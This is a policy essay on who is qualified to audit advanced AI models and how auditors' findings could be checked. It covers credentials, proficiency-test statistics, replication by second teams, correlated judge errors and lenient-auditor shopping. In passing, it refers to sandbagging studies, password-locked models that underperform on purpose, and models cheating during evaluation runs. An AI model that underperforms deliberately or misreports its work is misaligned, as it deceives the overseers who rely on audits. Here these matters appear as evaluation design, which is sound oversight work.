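Making developers pay is a partial solution to the cost of audits. The Code does this by requiring signatories to give external evaluators adequate time and resources, but this makes auditors more dependent on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller auditors could work as subcontractors or form consortia. Skilled staff probably cost far more than computing power, so any rule that demands skilled work will be expensive.

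A minimum based on tokens or days may also reward resource use over thought, since an auditor could meet it by leaving a bad scaffold running. On GAIA, the scaffolds with the best results often made fewer tool calls than plain ReAct. Rules that require specific steps are harder to satisfy mechanically. METR's guidelines require someone to read every test run that fell short and write down why. This is slow, but it makes it hard to overlook a model that failed because its instructions were cut off.

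## Who counts as a competent AI auditor?

An auditor needs skill to make good use of twenty business days. In finance, only people authorised by law may sign an audit opinion. AI auditing has no equivalent licence, and the rules that now call for AI audits either don't define the necessary skill or describe it mainly by degrees and past jobs.

### How financial auditors qualify

In the United States, the person who signs an audit opinion is normally a certified public accountant. Candidates must earn a degree with enough accounting coursework, pass a four-part national exam, and usually complete one or two years of work that a licensed accountant confirms. A state board grants the licence and can revoke it. To keep the licence, accountants in most states must take about 40 hours of courses a year. Firms that audit listed companies must also register with the PCAOB.

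People who test AI models face few comparable requirements:

| Step in finance | Nearest counterpart for people who test AI models |
|---|---|
| Examination | None in the EU Code or the Illinois audit law. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics |
| Supervised practice | The EU Code counts three years of relevant work, supervised or not |
| Licence | None. A draft federal bill would license auditing organisations |
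| Continuing education | None in the EU Code or the Illinois law |

Supervised practice would carry over to AI auditing most easily, since a newcomer can learn elicitation by working beside someone skilled at it. An examination is harder to copy because accountants study a large body of settled rules, and AI auditors have nothing similar.

Continuing education probably matters more in AI than in finance. An auditor whose training ended in early 2025 might still use a token budget far too small for newer models.

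Two members of Congress have released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act". Under it, the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire as auditors, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Virginia has passed a law requiring state officials to study whether a similar scheme would work.

### What the EU Code asks of testers

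The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closest to a list of qualifications. Appendix 3.4 requires a testing team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, such as biology for biological weapons. It offers three signs of such expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
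- having designed or developed a published method for evaluating models for that risk, which is also peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

One of these signs is enough, and the Code calls them only "indicative". A virologist with a doctorate and an engineer with three years in biosecurity could satisfy the list even if neither had ever built a scaffold. The second sign is the most relevant to testing models, but someone can design a good test and still be poor at eliciting a model's best performance on it.

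Appendix 3.5 requires more of independent external evaluators, who need significant expertise in the risk, as well as technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have information security protocols and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The Code does not specify how much experience is enough or how to recognise skill. A developer may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

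Under the Code, a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. It must first have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing outside test as a source of extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much uncertainty to add.

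The exemption is a reasonable answer to a real shortage, but its vague standard is open to abuse. A developer can avoid an outside test by reading "adequately qualified" strictly and rejecting every applicant, or get an easy test by reading it loosely and hiring a weak evaluator. The EU's AI Office can assess compliance, but the developer makes the first judgement.

During the final round of drafting, the think tank interface argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an assessor had failed. It expected this to give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to oversee assessors and set up a clear accreditation scheme. Appendix 3.5 provides for a search of about that length but no accreditation scheme, so no outside body certifies in advance that an evaluator is qualified.

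### Checking a company and testing a model

Accreditation does exist for a different kind of AI audit, which examines a company's AI management system. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and risk assessments through which the company controls its work on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for such systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it, including the competence of their auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general standard for certification bodies, and national accreditation bodies can check whether a certifier meets both. This resembles the arrangement in finance, where auditors must meet known criteria and another body oversees them.

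But these auditors check whether a company manages AI in an orderly way, by reading policies, interviewing staff and looking for evidence that people follow the procedures. A certificate does not show how many servers a model can break into, and an auditor can be very good at this work without knowing how to elicit a model's abilities.

Illinois has written the first American state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, and these audits also mainly check the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are developers' written procedures for managing catastrophic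 risks.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can break into servers, and to add safeguards if a model breaks into more than 5 out of 20. The developer's staff run the test as Auditor A did, allowing the model one reply and no tools, and record a score of 2. A compliance auditor finds records of the test, the score and a senior manager's approval, and can truthfully report that the developer followed its framework. A specialist in elicitation would notice that the model had no tools and suspect that the score was far too low. Auditor B recorded a score of 9, which would have triggered the safeguards.

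The law gives a careful compliance auditor a reason to ask about the tools, because the framework must describe how the developer incorporates industry best practices. But judging whether a test meets best practice takes skill in elicitation. An elicitation specialist, meanwhile, may not know how to find out whether the senior manager really had the power to delay a release. A complete audit needs both kinds of competence, though not necessarily in one person.

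### "Demonstrated competence" in Illinois

The first version of the Illinois bill was vaguer about who could do the audits. State senator John Curran complained in committee that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor, Capitol News Illinois reported. The legislature then added a requirement for "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models.

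The amendment probably rules out the neighbour, but it does not require an examination, a licence or a minimum number of past audits. The experience it mentions is in hiring experts, so an accounting firm that once brought in a safety researcher could claim to meet that part. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from finance, but AI auditors have no settled standards for testing models. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected after the change that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

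Readers can judge the auditor partly from the audit report, which must list the people involved, describe the methods and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. However, the developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted copy. An Illinois official may therefore have to judge the auditor from a redacted report, whereas a PCAOB inspector can reopen a financial auditor's file.

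### An auditor by December 31

The shortest deadline comes from the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment adds dates to the accord the companies signed in September. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

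The December commitments do not specify any qualifications for these auditors. Choosing them is harder because the companies must hire them at least a month before the minimum internal standards for their safety controls are due on January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Testing that would take people who can provoke a model into misbehaving, whereas an auditor of management systems could check only that the company has a process for preventing it. A company could meet the commitments by hiring either kind of auditor.

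### Where the auditors would come from

Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, does not expect a shortage of auditors. He told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms can already do the audits. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, describe a talent bottleneck, with only a small pool of technical experts. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern audits that need different skills. Large accounting firms have many people who can check compliance and internal controls, which is most of what Illinois requires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, which far fewer people have.

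Illinois has left some time to train more auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates roughly a year and a half between the bill's passage and the first audits. The companies that signed the White House accord had about three months between signing it and hiring auditors.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a team can't audit a role it lacks (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If a developer has specialists in training data, fine-tuning and security, the auditor needs them too. Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents are as useless to them as none, which makes interviewing part of an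 auditor's skill on his view.

His rule makes sense for checking how a company built a model. It is less suited to finding the most a model can do, where it is better to compare the auditors with the people who might misuse the model. An audit team could match every role at the developer and still lack anyone who can attack computer networks as well as a criminal group can. The rule would also be expensive for a small auditor, although it could cover the same roles with fewer people.

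Brundage and colleagues would draw the skills from several organisations and make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage describes "dream teams" that might combine people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. Academia could supply a lot of people, because many graduate students and researchers already have much of the technical skill and need only extra training. However, mixed teams can make it unclear which organisation is responsible for what, and a lead auditor might sign off on technical work they do not understand.

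The shortage also makes it harder to keep auditors independent. The people who know most about eliciting a model's abilities have often worked for a developer, and Kahn notes that developers lure qualified people away with lucrative offers. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them. Someone who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under another person's lead.

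Fees raise a similar problem. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a possible threat to the firm's independence. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each. To get below 10%, it would need at least 11 clients paying equal fees, and there may not be that many advanced developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take other kinds of work.

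Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. These evaluators would probably learn a lot about how the models work, but Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards object that people who share an office and social life with the staff would find it hard to criticise them.

### What AEF-1 covers

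The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating advanced AI. It prohibits payment that depends on the findings, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and lets them choose their methods, including how to elicit the property they are testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that one of AEF-1's "minimum operating conditions" is enough technical access for the evaluation.

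A skilled evaluator can do little without access, freedom from conflicts of interest and control over its methods, but none of these measures the evaluator's skill. Auditor A could have all three in full and still choose to allow the model only one reply and no tools.

### Credentials and demonstrated performance

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers. Above the basic certificate, auditors could earn endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation through their certified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work, which would keep the talent pool from shrinking. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work.

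Credentials are easy to check, and they give auditors a reason to behave well if an oversight body can revoke them. But they are useful as evidence of skill only if people who hold them find more problems than people who don't. This needs testing because auditing is hard. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, human reviewers with varying levels of experience in machine learning and AI safety missed most of the planted flaws. Years of experience are the easiest qualification to write into a rule, but a regulator should first find out whether they lead to better audits.

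The alternative is to make candidates show what they can do, for instance by finding behaviours that somebody has planted in a set of models. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, all the behaviours are equally hard, and a candidate's successes are independent of each other:

| Share of planted behaviours the candidate finds on average | Chance of passing with 10 behaviours | Chance of passing with 20 behaviours |
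|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% |

An exam with ten behaviours would stop nearly all the weak candidates but pass more than a third of the mediocre ones. Doubling the length would help but take a lot of time. The team in the sandbagging game spent 160 person-hours on five models, or 32 hours each. At that rate, 20 models would take 640 hours, which is 16 weeks of full-time work for one person. A practical exam would need much quicker tasks, and these might not test the patience and persistence that a real audit requires. It would also need to include harmless models, or a candidate could pass by flagging every model.

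Finding a planted behaviour is also not quite the same skill as raising a model's score. An exam in elicitation could give candidates a model and a set of tasks on which a strong team had already set a score to match. If that score was Auditor B's 9 servers out of 20, Auditor A would clearly fail with 2, whatever degrees its staff had. Candidates could use their normal scaffolds and auditor models, so the exam would test the combination of people and tools used in a real audit, while a PhD is evidence only about the people.

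Neither exam would show whether an auditor protects confidential information, resists pressure from a client or writes an honest report, so auditors would still need rules on conduct. A pass would also have to expire, because when a better scaffold raises the achievable score from 9 to 14, an auditor who still reaches only 9 is no longer getting the most out of the model.

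## How could agreement between auditors be checked?

An exam shows what an auditor could do on one occasion, but someone relying on a particular audit wants to know whether another competent auditor would have reached the same finding. There are three ways to check. A second team can look for model abilities that the first team missed. A proficiency test, in which many auditors examine the same model, can expose an auditor who usually scores models too low. A reviewer who inspects the audit file can catch mistakes and conclusions that go beyond the evidence.

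Nobody appears to compare AI auditors routinely in any of these ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise by the international network of government institutes since the one in July 2025. The June 2026 comparison involved only the Singaporean and Korean institutes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended regular public reports on audit quality, including whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but no such report seems to have appeared.

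### A second team that tries to beat the score

A second team that tries to beat the first team's score, as METR suggests, is more likely to find missed abilities than one that repeats the test. A repeat with the same scaffold, prompts and budget can reveal bad luck, faulty software or scoring errors, but it elicits the model's abilities as weakly as the original did. If a second team repeated Auditor A's test, giving the model one reply and no tools, the model might get into 1, 2 or 3 of the 20 servers, which would seem to confirm a score that is far too low. A team trying to beat A's score has a reason to add tools and a larger budget, and might reach Auditor B's 9.

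A higher score, if genuine, also settles the disagreement. If the second team gets into only 1 server, A's lower bound of 2 still holds. The second team's failure to get into more is some evidence that A did a good job, but how strong that evidence is depends on the second team's skill and how much its methods differ from A's.

METR does not say how large the improvement must be, so the teams would need to agree on a number beforehand. They would also have to decide whether the second team may see the first team's transcripts. Reading them saves time but may narrow the search. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditor models that began with summaries of earlier conversations probed the target much less. The second team could start without the transcripts and read them later.

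METR also suggests comparing the first team's projection with what the model is later found to be able to do. The comparison comes too late to affect a release, but over several models it would show whether an auditor habitually underestimates them.

### A proficiency test

Testing laboratories already check each other by examining the same item and comparing results. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for the competence of proficiency testing providers* (2023), also called ISO/IEC 17043, sets the rules for organisers. A companion standard, ISO 13528, gives the statistics. The usual score is:

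z = (x − X) ÷ s

Here x is the participant's result, X is the assigned value, which the organiser treats as correct, and s is the spread the organiser considers normal. Suppose X is 60%, s is 5 percentage points and an auditor reports 47%. Then z = (47 − 60) ÷ 5 = −2.6. Under the usual limits, a score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and anything in between, such as this auditor's −2.6, is a warning.

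The hard part for AI is choosing X. Laboratory organisers often use the average or median of the participants' results, which works well if errors in both directions roughly cancel out. Weak elicitation pushes scores down, so if most auditors are weak, the median will be too low. Suppose seven auditors report 38%, 39%, 40%, 41%, 43%, 47% and 60%, and the 60% is genuine:

| Auditor's result | z if X is the median (41%) | z if X is the best credible result (60%) |
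|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| 41% | 0 | −3.8 |
| 47% | 1.2 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 0 |

If X is set to the median, the only auditor who elicited the model well fails the test and the other six pass. In a draft of ISO 13528, ISO (2013) warns more generally that widespread use of a faulty method can bias a consensus, and that the calculated uncertainty will not reveal the bias. ISO (2022) still lists the participants' consensus as one of five ways to set X.

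Another of the five is to prepare an item with a known content, as a chemist does by adding a measured amount of a substance to a sample. For AI audits, the organiser could train a model to solve 60% of the tasks when given a password and far fewer without it. The auditors would then try to recover the full 60% without the password. But the draft cautions that an added substance often comes out of a sample more easily than one that occurs there naturally, and a planted ability may likewise be easier to recover than a natural one.

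The organiser could instead use the best credible result, which is the highest score left after reviewers remove successes due to cheating. This is still only a lower bound. An auditor who reports 72% would get a z of 2.4, which is normally a warning. In this case, the organiser should check the extra successes and, if they are real, raise X for everybody.

The test also has to be large enough. If a model has a 60% chance on each of 20 independent tasks, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a spread of 5 points would produce many false warnings. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation from luck falls to about 2.5 points. Uncertainty about X matters too. ISO/IEC describes an adjusted score for this, with u as the uncertainty of X:

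z′ = (x − X) ÷ √(s² + u²)

If u is also 5 points, the auditor who reported 47% gets a z′ of −1.8 and passes.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose proficiency tests for AI evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043. Where feasible, they would mix test cases into ordinary work without telling the evaluators, to see whether evaluators perform as well in routine audits as in exams. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors in otherwise verified cases when natural errors are too rare to test the checkers. For AI audits, a developer would probably have to help disguise the planted model as a normal release candidate.

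There may also be too few auditors. ISO/IEC notes that proficiency testing needs valid methods, suitable test items and enough participants to be financially viable, and that new fields may lack all three. It suggests ungraded trial rounds, or comparisons between as few as two laboratories, where the laboratory with the better-established method provides the reference. The government institutes could start with either.

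### Inspection of the audit file

A reviewer can reread the transcripts, logs and settings of a finished audit and repeat part of the work. The reviewer could find that a token cap ended most runs, that nobody noticed a model cheating, or that the tests don't support everything in the report. But a reviewer of Auditor A's file would need to run new tests to find out how much difference the missing tools made.

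In *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents, a second panel rating an agent from the same dossier of evidence reached the same overall level in 8 of 8 cases. When the dossier changed as well, the level was the same in only 11 of 22. A larger rerun used new panels and also changed the restrictions on them, and the level was the same in 27 of 30 cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that much of the disagreement arises when people gather the evidence, which a reviewer who only rereads one file cannot see.

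Repeating some of the work catches errors that rereading misses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI auditors looked for correct answers that models had reached by unsound reasoning. One model's answer included a claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime, and the auditor accepted it. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. The three auditor models also differed in strictness. Two flagged about 26% of answers, and the third flagged 46%.

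A reviewer would need at least these records:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Rerun the same model |
| Scaffold code, prompts and tools | Rebuild the set-up and look for obvious omissions |
| Transcripts of every run, including discarded ones | Look for refusals, crashes and cheating |
| Tokens used and reason for stopping, for each run | See whether the budget was too small |
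| Scoring code, judge instructions and manual changes | Score a sample again |
| Test plan, with the date of every change | See whether the auditor changed the rules after seeing results |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their approach, including the reasons for key judgements, in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce it. Public reports contain much less, though confidential files may contain more. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various subjects. The average score was 1.15 for methods, 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid.

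The reviewer also has to know who could have changed the records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the lowest grade to an AI agent's own account of what it did. Logs that the provider controls rank higher because the agent cannot alter them, although the provider still can. Records that an outside witness can use to detect later changes rank above those, and records made in secure hardware rank highest because the hardware also guards against fabrication from the start.

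A record that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a web-checking tool that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. In 74 cases it returned exactly that amount, so the digital fingerprint may have covered only the beginning of the page. A log that cuts off long transcripts would have the same flaw. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to include whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it leaves out.

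### Why agreement is not accuracy

Auditors who use the same scaffold can agree on a score that is far too low. A shared judge model can also give both auditors the same wrong verdict on a transcript. High kappa or alpha values would not reveal either problem, since they measure only agreement.

Using several judge models helps less than one might expect. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much independent evidence as this number of separate judges:

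effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

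More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, that each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, and together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six strong ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the original three models' 93.3%, so more independent evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict. Neither study covered full audits, where the correlations may differ.

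Ghanem and Al-Bander offer a simple model of what shared tools do. Suppose a fault in a shared scaffold makes every auditor who uses it miss an ability 20% of the time, and each auditor otherwise misses it independently 30% of the time. Then:

chance that k auditors all miss it = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30ᵏ

One auditor misses the ability 44% of the time. Five auditors with the same scaffold all miss it 20.2% of the time, and adding more cannot bring this below 20%. Two auditors with unrelated scaffolds, each with a 44% miss rate, would both miss it only 19.4% of the time (0.44²) if their misses were independent. That assumption is optimistic because some abilities are hard for every auditor to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to an older experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence predicts.

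Human reviewers can make the same mistakes as a model. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives the example of a person and a model who both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A comparison of auditors should therefore report which tools, tasks and judges they shared. It should also include some abilities deliberately planted in the audited model, so that organisers can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

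### Cost, confidentiality and changing models

A complete second audit could double the cost, but not every audit needs one. If a second team re-examined one audit in ten at the same price, total spending would rise by about 10%. Picking the audits at random after they finish would give every auditor a reason to be careful. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers fund a protected reserve to pay for replication, which neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto. They also propose inspecting a mix of random audits, high-stakes audits and audits that draw credible complaints, and making auditors pay for further testing if their conclusions lack support.

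Developers may object that every extra reviewer could leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some team members, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A second team could work under the same conditions. The test tasks also need protection, because a developer could train its models on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to do this, and suggest that auditors add marked data that could later reveal a breach.

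Models also change between audits. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading laboratories at about two months, and developers can update a model without releasing a new one. If a second team gets a higher score from a later version, the model may have improved. The developer could prevent this confusion by keeping the audited version, with its original safeguards and settings, available until the checks are finished. When the developer replaces that version, the old finding may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and downgrading it automatically when a material change breaks them. Automated tests of a model's outputs can help detect unannounced changes.

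### Companies that choose lenient auditors

A company that can choose its auditor may pick one that is unlikely to find much. Weak elicitation makes this choice easy to hide, because an auditor who tests poorly can truthfully report a low score. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

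The best evidence on a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that when factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck a random selection of their reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Reporting improved and pollution fell, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds studies of development programmes.

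The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Rechecking a factory's emissions is also easier than establishing the most a model can do. If AI auditors were paid fixed fees and checked only by repeating their tests, they could still save money by doing little elicitation. They would have more reason to try hard if a second team tried to beat their scores.

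Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar pool for AI. Developers would pay compulsory fees, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the auditors. A developer could object to an auditor with a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. Auditors would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from direct payment by the audited company, but do not endorse a particular alternative because there is little evidence on which works best. In the meantime, they favour standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor that accepts less access or less freedom to publish.
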